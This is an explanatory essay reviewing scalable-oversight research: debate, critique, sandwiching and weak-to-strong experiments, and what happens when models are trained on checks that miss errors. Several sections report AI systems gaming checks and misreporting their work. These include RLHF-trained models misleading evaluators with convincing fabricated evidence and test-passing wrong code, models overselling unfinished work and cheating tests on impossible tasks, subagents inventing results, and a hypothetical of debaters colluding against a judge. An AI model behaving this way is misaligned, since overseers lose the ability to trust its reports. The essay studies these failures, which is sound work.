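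Other fields also have trouble evaluating their work. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* points out that a developer can't score each drug idea by whether it eventually cures Alzheimer's disease, because finding out would take far too long. A machine-learning method can also score well on a benchmark and be useless elsewhere. According to the essay, only the final question in AI safety, whether people can safely build a superintelligent system, is unusually hard to verify. Reviewers can judge whether an AI safety paper is technically correct about as well as they can in other fields.

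If so, companies that want AI systems to do research in biology or computer science will have a commercial reason to develop better ways of evaluating that research. Carlsmith expects some of these methods to carry over to alignment research, but he notes that failure is often less serious in other fields. For example, developers can usually try again after a failed training run.

Leike makes a more specific case for optimism in *Alignment is not solved*, writing that researchers have already found ways to measure progress on many alignment questions. For example, they can use performance gap recovered (PGR) to compare methods of training a strong model with weak supervision. They can also have one AI system try to provoke another into misbehaving, for instance by threatening to shut it down, while a third judges the result. Leike calls this audit very imperfect but the best available measure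 of current models' alignment.

He does not claim that this solves the harder problem. Current models' outputs are still mostly understandable, and he expects many present methods to work less well when that changes. He reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, though they were a focus of his team's oversight research for much of 2025. His best guess is that more reasoning did not help with the fuzzy tasks the team had labels for. He hopes AI systems can automate most alignment research without mastering such tasks.

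These arguments mostly concern different parts of the work.

| Part of alignment research | Available check | Whose argument covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs and code for experiments | Formal methods and tests | Bowkis and colleagues agree that success here is verifiable |
| Improving a measure such as PGR | The score itself | Leike's case for measurable progress |
| Explaining how current models behave | More experiments | Carlsmith's comparison with normal science |
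| Identifying threats and choosing research directions | Mostly argument at first | Carlsmith's doubts about conceptual research |
| Predicting whether a future model will be safe | Indirect evidence from other models | Bowkis and colleagues' main argument |
| Combining the evidence before deployment | No direct check | Bowkis and colleagues; Carlsmith agrees that this is partly conceptual |

The divisions are less clear in practice. A reader who replied to Leike's essay pointed out that a model writing research code also decides what to plot and which patterns deserve attention. Similarly, before a team can count how often a model misbehaves in tests, someone has to choose the tests and decide what counts as misbehaviour. Reviewers could confirm the count and still overlook a bad choice of tests.

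Carlsmith hopes to start with research that is easier to check and use it to improve evaluation of the rest. But developers still have to predict how the next model will behave before they deploy it, even if almost all of the research behind that prediction was easy to check.

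## How much of the success of oversight experiments comes from cheap checks?

Reviewers often miss errors in research and strategy, so it matters whether oversight experiments succeeded because their judges had something easier to check. The experiments differ a good deal in what they let judges see, and a few also measured what happened when there was no easy check.

### Help from an unreliable chatbot

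In Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, people answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a fallible chatbot. Some questions came from the MMLU exam benchmark. The others came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension set, and were about a long story that participants had only five minutes to consult.

| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
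| Chatbot alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the chatbot | 75% | 77% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90% | 94% |

The chatbot's help closed about 55% of the distance between unaided people and experts on the exams, and about 63% on the stories.

Participants could check answers to the story questions with very little effort because the text stayed on the screen. They asked the chatbot for a quotation and then looked for it in the story. When the chatbot paraphrased, they searched for an unusual word it had mentioned.

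Participants had no similar check for the exam questions because they could not search the web. They asked the chatbot for definitions before showing it the whole question, or asked whether each answer choice was true or false, restarting the conversation between choices. These tactics reveal inconsistent answers, but not false claims that the chatbot repeats every time. Bowman and colleagues report that participants learned to trust the chatbot's factual claims and distrust its arithmetic.

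People improved more on the stories (28 points) than on the exam (18 points), as one would expect if quotations helped. But they also started lower on the stories, so they had more room to improve, and the shares of the gap closed are fairly similar. People improved on the exam without any source to check, which counts against the strongest version of the worry. Much of that improvement probably came from the chatbot supplying facts they did not know.

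Two other findings are less encouraging for fuzzy tasks. Participants wrote in their notes that the chatbot was less useful for questions of interpretation, such as a story's message, because it tended to invent details. This finding does not come from a separate measurement of accuracy. Participants were also too confident. When their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 88% of the time on the stories and 81% on the exams.

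Participants saw the right answer after each question, which no overseer of a fuzzy task could expect. This feedback seems to have taught them little, as their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work, but it may have helped them settle on good tactics early.

### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

The early debate experiments failed. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a text wrote one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the full text did no better with these arguments than without them, but did better with short extracts that a person had picked from the text. A follow-up by the same team, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*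 (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, and the judges still did not improve.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a better result from a more elaborate design. The debaters included 12 members of New York University's debate team, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations from the story. The software highlighted the quotations, so the judge knew they were genuine.

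Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and is assigned the wrong one half the time. Judges had almost no idea of the answer before the debates, and in 91% of them they began within five points of even odds.

A hypothetical example shows how much a judge's accuracy can depend on a guarantee that quotations are genuine. Suppose 80% of stories contain a persuasive passage for the right answer and, independently, 20% contain one for the wrong answer. A judge who sides with whichever debater has such a passage, and flips a coin when both or neither do, will be right 80% of the time (0.64 + 0.32/2). If the debaters can make up passages without being caught, both will always have one, and the judge will be right only 50% of the time.

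When two advisers argue about a company's strategy or the ethics of a policy, nothing guarantees their evidence in this way. They can quote documents accurately, but they usually disagree about what the documents imply.

Genuine quotations alone can't explain why debate beat consultancy, because consultants could quote the story too. They showed judges more of it, 5.8% on average compared with 3.5% in debates. But the judge of a consultancy had no opposing debater to bring up the passages the consultant left out. Michael and colleagues found that 52% of the mistakes in consultancies involved a judge failing to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The quotation check seems to have helped more when someone had a reason to use it against the other side.

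The team also tried GPT-4 as debater and consultant. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, no real difference. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as human debaters (127 characters against 362). But it was also worse at answering its opponent's points, so the shortage of quotations may not have been the main reason its debates did no better than its consultancies.

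### Taking the quotations away

The best evidence on quotations comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which used AI debaters and the same kind of story question. A program compared every quotation with the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and the judge was told to trust only the verified ones.

| Accuracy | Model as judge | Person as judge |
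|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Debate therefore added 28 points for both kinds of judge. A model that could read the story scored 92.5%.

Khan and colleagues then had GPT-4-Turbo judge three versions of the debates, in which the debaters could use both arguments and quotations, only arguments, or only quotations. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, so the debaters' own words made its judgments worse. The team thinks this is because prose gives the side with the wrong answer more room to mislead.

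The human judges also relied on quotations, and 13 of the 16 who filled in a survey said they based their decisions mostly on them. When human judges chose the wrong answer in a debate, the most common cause was the honest debater's poor choice of quotations, which contributed to 67% of the errors. In 26% of the errors, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

This is the only experiment here that changes the check while keeping the questions, debaters and judge the same. It supports the claim that easy checks caused much of the success, at least for debates about hidden stories. But removing the quotations removes both the check and the information in them. An experimenter could separate the two by keeping the quotations and removing only the marks that identify the genuine ones.

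Khan and colleagues similarly limit their conclusions to settings where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without it, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was true.

Experimenters can remove questions that are hard to settle even with genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. Michael and colleagues left out questions that needed only a sentence or two of context, so quotations were less decisive. However, they had trouble with ambiguous questions, and told judges to choose the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct. A judge could then reason about what the writer probably meant. Ethical questions have no such writer, and Michael and colleagues caution that debate may work differently on political and ethical issues.

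### When nothing is hidden

Khan and colleagues had also tried debate on questions where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. With GPT-4 in every role, debate did worse than the best ordinary way of prompting a single model on nine of ten question sets. Debate also didn't help when the weaker model Claude 2 judged GPT-4's debates. The team suggests that a judge with all the information can ignore the debate and rely on its own knowledge, and that Claude 2 was not good enough at weighing arguments.

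Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, turned this into a systematic comparison across nine tasks. They used 128 questions from each task and gave every question two possible answers.

- In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. They could quote it, and a program confirmed whether each passage was genuine.
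- Five tasks hid nothing. They covered exam questions, school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions and very hard science questions.
- One task combined text and images, which the judge could also see.

Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters, and four models served as judges. The table compares how each judge did after a debate with how it did when answering the question directly, without the article.

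| Judge | Article hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

On the image task, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, the difference was not significant (p = 0.11).

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. With those two judges, debate gave a small advantage or none when nothing was hidden. Even the positive result is modest evidence, because if debate made no difference to any of the four judges, there would still be about a 19% chance that at least one of four independent tests was significant at the 5% level. But a p-value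 of 0.1 doesn't show that debate is useless.

Hiding an article from the judge also distorts the comparison with direct answering, because it lowers the judge's accuracy without debate. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time after any debate. If an article is hidden and the judge would otherwise guess between two answers, debate adds 25 percentage points. If nothing is hidden and the judge would be right 75% of the time alone, debate adds nothing. The gain differs even though the debate is equally reliable in both cases.

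Some of the tasks without a hidden article were also easy to check. Someone can check a school arithmetic problem by redoing it, or a logic puzzle by applying the stated rules one at a time. The team read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which the judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had chosen the wrong answer, and 11 of these mistakes were plain logical errors. The judge failed to carry out the available check, even though the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw correctly.

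In six of the 12 mistaken verdicts on common misconceptions, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater picked a reading that suited the wrong answer. In another, nobody could have decided the answer without verified information from outside the debate. Twelve examples are too few to estimate a rate, but fuzzy questions would give debaters far more chances to argue over what the question means.

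In one pair of tasks, Kenton and colleagues came close to a controlled comparison by using the same hard science questions, from a benchmark called GPQA, with and without a hidden text. The text was an expert's explanation of the right answer, which the debaters could quote. But it also gave the debaters knowledge they might otherwise lack, so any difference between the two versions would reflect more than the quotation check.

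### Debate against consultancy

Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies across the tasks, including those where nothing was hidden from the judges. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore doesn't require verified quotations.

Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for debate, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%. If debate beats consultancy, that shows that an opposing debater protects judges from a misleading adviser, but not that judges do better with debaters than they would alone.

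The team also let the AI adviser choose its own side, which is closer to how people use AI systems. On the tasks with nothing hidden, it chose the right answer 84% of the time. Judges who heard only a single adviser accepted its wrong choices about as readily as its right ones. Judges who heard a debate rejected far more of the wrong choices, but also somewhat more of the right ones. Overall, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both formats, and weaker judges were more accurate with the single adviser.

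An overseer might still prefer debate if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, because a lower false acceptance rate can then be worth some lost accuracy. Debate therefore helped on these tasks, but more narrowly than the story experiments suggest.

In all of these experiments, the debaters are told to oppose each other. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which also found debate promising, points out that advanced systems might collaborate to deceive the judge. Verified quotations would do little to protect the judge if both debaters agreed to leave out the decisive passage.

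### Critics, and judges who check them

In a simpler arrangement, one model criticises an answer and a person assesses the criticism. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested this mainly on summaries of short texts. The people judging the summaries had the text, so they could check a critique by rereading a few lines.

Evaluators who saw a model's critiques reported more flaws and gave lower ratings, without taking noticeably longer. Reports of minor flaws increased the most, but reports of serious flaws increased too. Most of the flaws they reported drew on the model's suggestions, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used.

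This success was measured less reliably than success in the debate experiments, though it may apply more widely, because judging a summary is fuzzier than answering a multiple-choice question. A longer list of flaws is an improvement only if the flaws are real, and the assisted people decided that themselves. Critiques also helped to find flaws that people had deliberately planted in some of the summaries, which is firmer evidence.

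Saunders and colleagues also separated three abilities: producing a good answer, recognising whether an answer is good, and explaining what is wrong with it. They found signs that even large models can detect flaws that they cannot or do not explain. Without an explanation, a flaw is harder to check. A person who reads "the summary leaves out the second witness" can look for the witness in the text, but if the model only says that the summary is bad, they have to trust the model or check the whole summary themselves.

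Recent experiments have looked directly at whether judges check what critics tell them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) used code and logic tasks that a program can score. One model proposed an answer, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged. Debate was again compared with consultancy, and it helped significantly in three of the five combinations of models tested. In all three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tried to verify the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

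In the other two combinations, debate made no difference. Those judges' verification rate fell by tens of percentage points when a critic took part. They seem to have relied on the critic instead of checking claims themselves.

Five combinations is a small sample, and the models that benefited were also the more capable ones, so verification may partly be a sign of general ability. The result still adds something to the experiment with quotations, because an easy check does little if the judge stops using it, and getting help may cause judges to stop.

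Rebuttals made no measurable difference in this study, and a single independent critique gave most of the benefit. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. also found that extra rounds of debate did not make judges more accurate. More rounds should have helped if debate worked by exposing an opponent's errors over several rounds, so judges seem to have benefited instead from being shown one checkable point. These experiments hardly test Irving, Christiano and Amodei's theoretical argument for debate, which relies on long exchanges that narrow a dispute down to something simple.

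*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* is harder to fit into this pattern. Debate made its human judges more accurate, and the same debater took part in every condition, so differences between conditions came from the judges. The human judges lacked expertise in the subject, and the researchers measured each judge's accuracy on the relevant topics before the debate. Their position is closer to that of an overseer facing a more knowledgeable system than the position of judges who can't see a story. If debate helps people who lack expertise, then it can succeed without a hidden text. However, the gain in accuracy doesn't show how the judges decided whom to believe, and they may have found claims they could check against what they already knew.

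### Training on a weaker model's labels

In Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments, a large model learns from a small model's labels, and no judge reads arguments or looks up quotations. The experiments measure success by performance gap recovered (PGR), where 1 means the large model did as well as it would have if trained on correct labels.

| Task | What the model has to do | Typical PGR |
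|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Choose the right label for a piece of text | Often above 0.5 for the largest models |
| Chess puzzles | Find the best first move | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors; above 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size |
| Reward modelling | Predict which of two chatbot replies a person preferred | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

Of these tasks, reward modelling is the closest to a fuzzy one, since people disagree about which reply is better. It had the worst results, as critics of easy test tasks would predict. Burns and colleagues improved the language results further by training the large model to give more weight to its own confident answers. PGR reached nearly 0.8 in the most difficult case, which paired the smallest supervisor with the largest student.

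Chess does not fit the same explanation, because clear answers were evidently not enough for weak supervision to work there. Chess puzzles have definite solutions, yet PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. PGR also fell as the student became larger, whereas it rose on the language tasks.

Low PGR on preferences could also have a statistical cause. When people disagree about which reply is better, even a model trained on their own labels can't predict them all, so the ceiling is low. If the weak supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 70%, a one-point error in measuring the large model's score moves PGR by 0.1. With a ceiling of 90%, the same error moves it by only about 0.03. This noise makes PGR less precise, but it would not by itself make PGR low every time.

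*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses mathematical bounds and experiments with language models to argue that success is limited mainly by how well the weak model generalises, how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and whether the strong model trains for so long that it copies the supervisor's mistakes. The difficulty of checking answers is not among these limits. But a fuzzy task could worsen all three, because a supervisor that is confident and systematically wrong will produce labels that are bad but consistent enough to copy.

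Weak-to-strong training therefore needs a different criticism from debate. Its overseer doesn't check anything, so easy checks can't explain its success. But researchers depended on crisp tasks to develop it, because they needed correct labels to compute PGR, which they used to compare and improve training methods.

### Do the gains follow the cheap checks?

The table sets out the experiments in which an overseer had to judge something.

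| Experiment | Cheap check available | Result with it | Where the check was missing or unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, stories | Finding a quotation in the text | 49% to 77% | Less help with interpretation, according to participants |
| Bowman and colleagues, exams | Only consistency between the chatbot's replies | 57% to 75% | This task had no source to check from the start |
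| Michael and colleagues | Certified quotations | 84% in debate, 74% in consultancy | Not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations | 48% to 76% for models, 60% to 88% for people | Lower accuracy with arguments alone |
| Kenton and colleagues | Verified passages | Debate beat direct answering for three of four judges | It did so for one of four when nothing was hidden |
| Saunders and colleagues | Rereading a short text | People reported more flaws | Not tested |
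| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Verifying the critic's claims | Gains in three of five combinations | No gain in the two where judges verified much less |

Gains in oversight experiments do tend to appear where judges have easy checks. In debates about stories the judge cannot read, verified quotations probably account for much of the improvement. Kenton and colleagues interpret Khan and colleagues' results the same way, and add that people overseeing far more capable systems may have no equivalent of a quotation checker. Parrish and colleagues' early failures also support this view, because extracts from the text helped their judges when arguments did not.

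But easy checks explain only part of this success. Bowman and colleagues' participants gained 18 points on exam questions even though they had no source to check. Adding an opponent also made judges more accurate than they were with a lone consultant, even though the lone consultant supplied more genuine quotations.

It would be a mistake to estimate the size of the effect by comparing one study with another. For example, Bowman and colleagues' chatbot closed about 55% of the gap on exam questions, where there was no text to consult. Khan and colleagues' debates closed about 60% of the gap for model judges, who had verified quotations. Taken alone, this would suggest that the check hardly matters. Kenton and colleagues' results, on the other hand, could suggest that it is almost everything. Neither inference is sound, because the studies also differ in other ways:

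- **Hidden information.** A judge without the story has to depend on the debaters, while a judge with the full question can ignore them.
- **Difficulty.** A judge who already does well has little room to improve, and very hard questions can defeat the debaters too. When Khan and colleagues tried GPQA, the debaters did not know enough to argue persuasively.
- **Skill.** People were better judges than models on the same debates, and Gemma 7B gained nothing even from verified passages.
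- **The comparison.** Some studies measure improvement over answering alone, and others over a consultant who is wrong half the time.

Kenton and colleagues come closest to testing across many tasks whether easy checks make oversight succeed, but when they removed the quotation check, they also removed the judge's disadvantage of not being able to read the source text. Khan and colleagues removed only the quotations and kept the story hidden. Their result is good evidence that the check raised accuracy when GPT-4-Turbo judged answers to questions about short science-fiction stories. Nobody has yet run the same comparison on a task where experts disagree, partly because it is hard to remove a check and still have a way to score the answers.

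## What happens when systems are trained on checks that miss errors?

In most oversight experiments, the judges' verdicts don't change the model being judged. But developers also train models on verdicts, which changes which errors the models make. A check that misses a fifth of errors may still help someone reading a single answer, but if training repeatedly rewards a model for passing that check, the errors that remain will mostly be ones the check misses.

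### Fixing an error or hiding it

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. A checker accepts every right answer and catches 80 of the wrong ones. Training then removes 76 of those 80 errors but none of the other 20, because the checker rewards them as if they were right.

A caught error can disappear because the model now gives the right answer, or because it now makes a mistake that the checker misses. Both outcomes earn the same reward. The table compares a case in which the model fixes all 76 errors with one in which it fixes 46 and replaces the other 30 with errors the checker misses.

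| | Before training | All 76 fixed | 46 fixed, 30 hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the checker catches | 80 | 4 | 4 |
| Errors the checker misses | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Total errors | 100 | 24 | 54 |
| Share of errors that the checker misses | 20% | 83% | 93% |
| Accuracy of accepted answers | 97.8% | 98.0% | 95.0% |

In both cases, the share of answers that pass rises from 92.0% to 99.6%. If the model fixes all 76 errors, its real accuracy rises by the same amount, from 90.0% to 97.6%. The pass rate then fairly measures the improvement, though the checker misses most of the remaining errors. If the model instead makes 30 of the errors undetectable to the checker, real accuracy rises only to 94.6%, and an answer that passes is less likely to be correct than before training.

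An overseer who tested the checker before training would find that it caught 80% of errors. If the checker caught four errors after training, the overseer would estimate that there were five in total, when there were really 24 or 54. A false acceptance rate measured before training can therefore be much too low afterwards.

Training can fix errors or hide them, depending partly on which is easier for the model. On a hard problem, a convincing wrong answer may be easier to find than the right one. If the checker also rejects some right answers, training can make the model less accurate, because a clear but wrong explanation may score higher than a correct but confusing one. All of this can happen without the model having a goal of deceiving anyone.

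This is another reason why Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to be harder to spot in AI-generated research than in human research. People also learn what reviewers like, but training optimises an AI system's research for human approval much more heavily. The remaining errors should therefore tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

### People who approved more and knew less

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has this effect on people. They used two tasks with known answers so they could compare what people approved with what was correct.

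In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They had the passage and three minutes per question. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

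Wen and colleagues trained the models on three rewards that imitated human approval. Two were for the reading task. One came from a model trained to predict people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from a model trained to predict which of two chatbot replies Chatbot Arena users would prefer. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train such a model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward matched the students' verdicts better than actual correctness did.

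| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Training the models made people approve more of their answers in every case, but the models' accuracy barely rose. After one kind of training, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two answers, which is worse than guessing.

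Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. People were more likely to believe its wrong answers to these questions after training, so the rates didn't rise merely because training had fixed the obvious errors and left the subtle ones. This result is closer to the third column of the invented example than to the second.

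Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, made more errors after the model was trained, so the change was not due to a few gullible ones. It was not due to less effort either, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The trained models' work differed from the untrained models' in ways that explain the evaluators' errors. In the reading task, both versions invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more convincing and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. In the programming task, the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote, but some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all three to five of the student's tests, which the model had never seen. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, which left the students more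 dependent on testing.

In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead. The models became more accurate, and their errors misled people far less often. This suggests that flaws in the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment has limits. The models were small even for 2024, with about seven billion parameters, and the evaluators had only three minutes, too little time to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words) carefully. The programming reward was also only a stand-in for human judgement. A patient expert might have caught many of the errors that the evaluators missed, but developers can't afford one for every answer used in training.

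Training can mislead people even on questions with clear right answers, as it did on both of these tasks. Wen and colleagues could discover the problem because they knew the right answers. On a fuzzy task, the same training might have looked like a success, because approval would have been the only score.

They also tried to detect the trained model's errors from its internal activity. An existing method had spotted bad code almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, but it did little better than guessing on wrong programs from the model trained on simple tests. A detector that works on errors that researchers deliberately trained into a model may therefore fail on errors from ordinary training.

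### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

In software, researchers can compare an easy check, a project's automated tests, with the judgement of its maintainers, who must be able to understand the code and safely build on it.

For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's changes passed the project's hidden tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then examined 15 of the changes, each from a different task, and found that none was ready to use without further work.

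Four of these 15 changes had passed the tests. One still had a flaw in its main function, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a change that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole task. These are rough estimates from METR's staff, who did not maintain the projects.

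In the later study, METR (2026), four real maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes from five models, the newest released in September 2025. The changes were solutions to problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark scored by automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. After this correction, the acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

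The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for breaking the project's conventions, and others for more serious problems, such as damaging unrelated code or failing to solve the problem. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the maintainers' acceptance rate hardly improved, but many changes went from failing the tests to passing them with poor code quality. A team that looked only at test results would have seen more progress than the maintainers did.

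This fits the idea that scores rise faster than quality, but it doesn't show that training hid any errors. Tests of a program's behaviour aren't meant to measure its documentation or style. METR also found that maintainers' acceptance rose more slowly than the test score, by about 10 percentage points a year, but the difference was only weakly significant and largely disappeared when METR included only models that were leading when released.

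Even a widening gap would be ambiguous. Suppose maintainers always reject half of the changes that pass. If the pass rate rises from 40% to 80%, the gap grows from 20 to 40 points, although no error has become harder to see. A fall in the share of passing changes that maintainers accept would be better evidence of hidden errors, particularly if models had trained against similar tests.

METR does not claim that the models were unable to satisfy maintainers. The models had one attempt, while human developers usually get comments and revise their work. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style.

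### Two research questions and their original authors

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, made a similar comparison for research. They took the main questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, one about controlling the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting changes in data that make a model unreliable. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power to answer each question and write a paper. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results.

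The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and produced complete manuscripts. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to badly chosen data, conclusions that didn't follow from the experiments and writing that was hard to understand. One agent tried a few ways of building a detector, none of which worked, and then argued that no such detector could exist.

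It is easy to check whether code runs, but not whether an experiment answers an interesting question. The agents' pattern of success is what we would expect if training works best on tasks that are easy to check, but also if research judgement is simply harder than engineering. Two papers are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

The agents' failures were mostly visible. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents abandoned attractive claims when experiments failed to support them. Five subagents (copies of the model given part of the work) invented or misrepresented results, but the main agent, which was told to check their work, caught all five. Separate AI reviewers also raised many of the complaints human experts later made, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance during revision.

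The agents nevertheless made poor use of these reviews. They responded to basic criticisms by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts. An accurate review may do little good if the model responds only by qualifying its claims, or if it can choose a more lenient reviewer.

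It is unclear how accurate the reviews were. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The human graders may have been biased, because they knew AI had written the papers and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar weaknesses.

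### Work that looks finished

Ryan Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research describes overselling that is harder to see. He mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large, difficult tasks, often leaving them to work alone for long periods. The models tended to mention problems only in ways that were easy to overlook.

For instance, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The model added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because they tested the unchanged code. The model described its work as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the conversion, it answered that it had not.

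Asking another copy of the model to review the work helped, but he found that confident write-ups often misled the reviewers. They were much more likely to notice cheating if he told them what kind to look for. He also noticed that the reviewers' ratings could be a poor measure of real progress, partly because attempts that cheated looked better while achieving less.

Greenblatt thinks the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training. If a grader notices failed attempts more easily than missing parts, a model can get more reward by skipping the difficult parts and not mentioning them. The same incentive could explain why models seemed to avoid testing a program from start to finish, since that might reveal a failure that a narrower test would miss.

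He also reports that models seem to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check, and he suspects the cause is partly separate. One possible explanation is that a grader who can't tell careful work from plausible filler will reward both equally, so training does little to encourage careful work.

Greenblatt draws on his own experience and other people's impressions, but he notes that his tasks are unusually difficult and that people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming would see fewer of these problems. He can't always tell whether a model is overselling its work or has failed to understand the task. His explanation is a guess about training he did not observe.

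### Cheating on tasks that nobody can complete

The developers have measured some of this behaviour in their own tests. One useful design gives a model a coding task that has no honest solution. Any claim of success must be false, so an experimenter can score honesty without judging difficult work.

Bowkis and colleagues cite two such results from 2026 system cards, the reports developers publish about new models. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible task in 29% of attempts, although OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes it as a model that checks its work and keeps going until it is done.

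These figures support Greenblatt's claim that recent models sometimes fake success, but they don't show how often it happens in his kind of work. Impossible tasks are rare in ordinary use, and they leave a model with no way to succeed honestly. The two numbers also don't show which model is more honest, because one measures how often a model tried to cheat a test and the other measures how often a model told the user that a task was complete.

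The rate of cheating also depends on the instructions. According to the technology site All Things How, Opus 4.6 and the newer Opus 4.7 both had a default cheating rate of 45%. Telling them not to cheat reduced the rate to 37.5% for Opus 4.6 and 12.5% for Opus 4.7.

Figures from real work are far lower. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in about 0.25% of coding tasks by OpenAI's employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something users would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as making up research results. The figure covers only serious misbehaviour, so it would leave out much of the mild overselling that Greenblatt describes. It also leaves out anything that the people or programs doing the counting missed.

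### Would better graders solve the problem?

A careful reader can easily catch many of these errors, as Bowkis and colleagues accept for current models. Greenblatt often got an honest answer by asking whether the work was complete, and METR's reviewers could list what was missing from each change. A developer could add such faults to a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader scores one by one, and train models to avoid them. METR suggests that if language models can judge these less measurable qualities well, the gap between tests and human review need not last.

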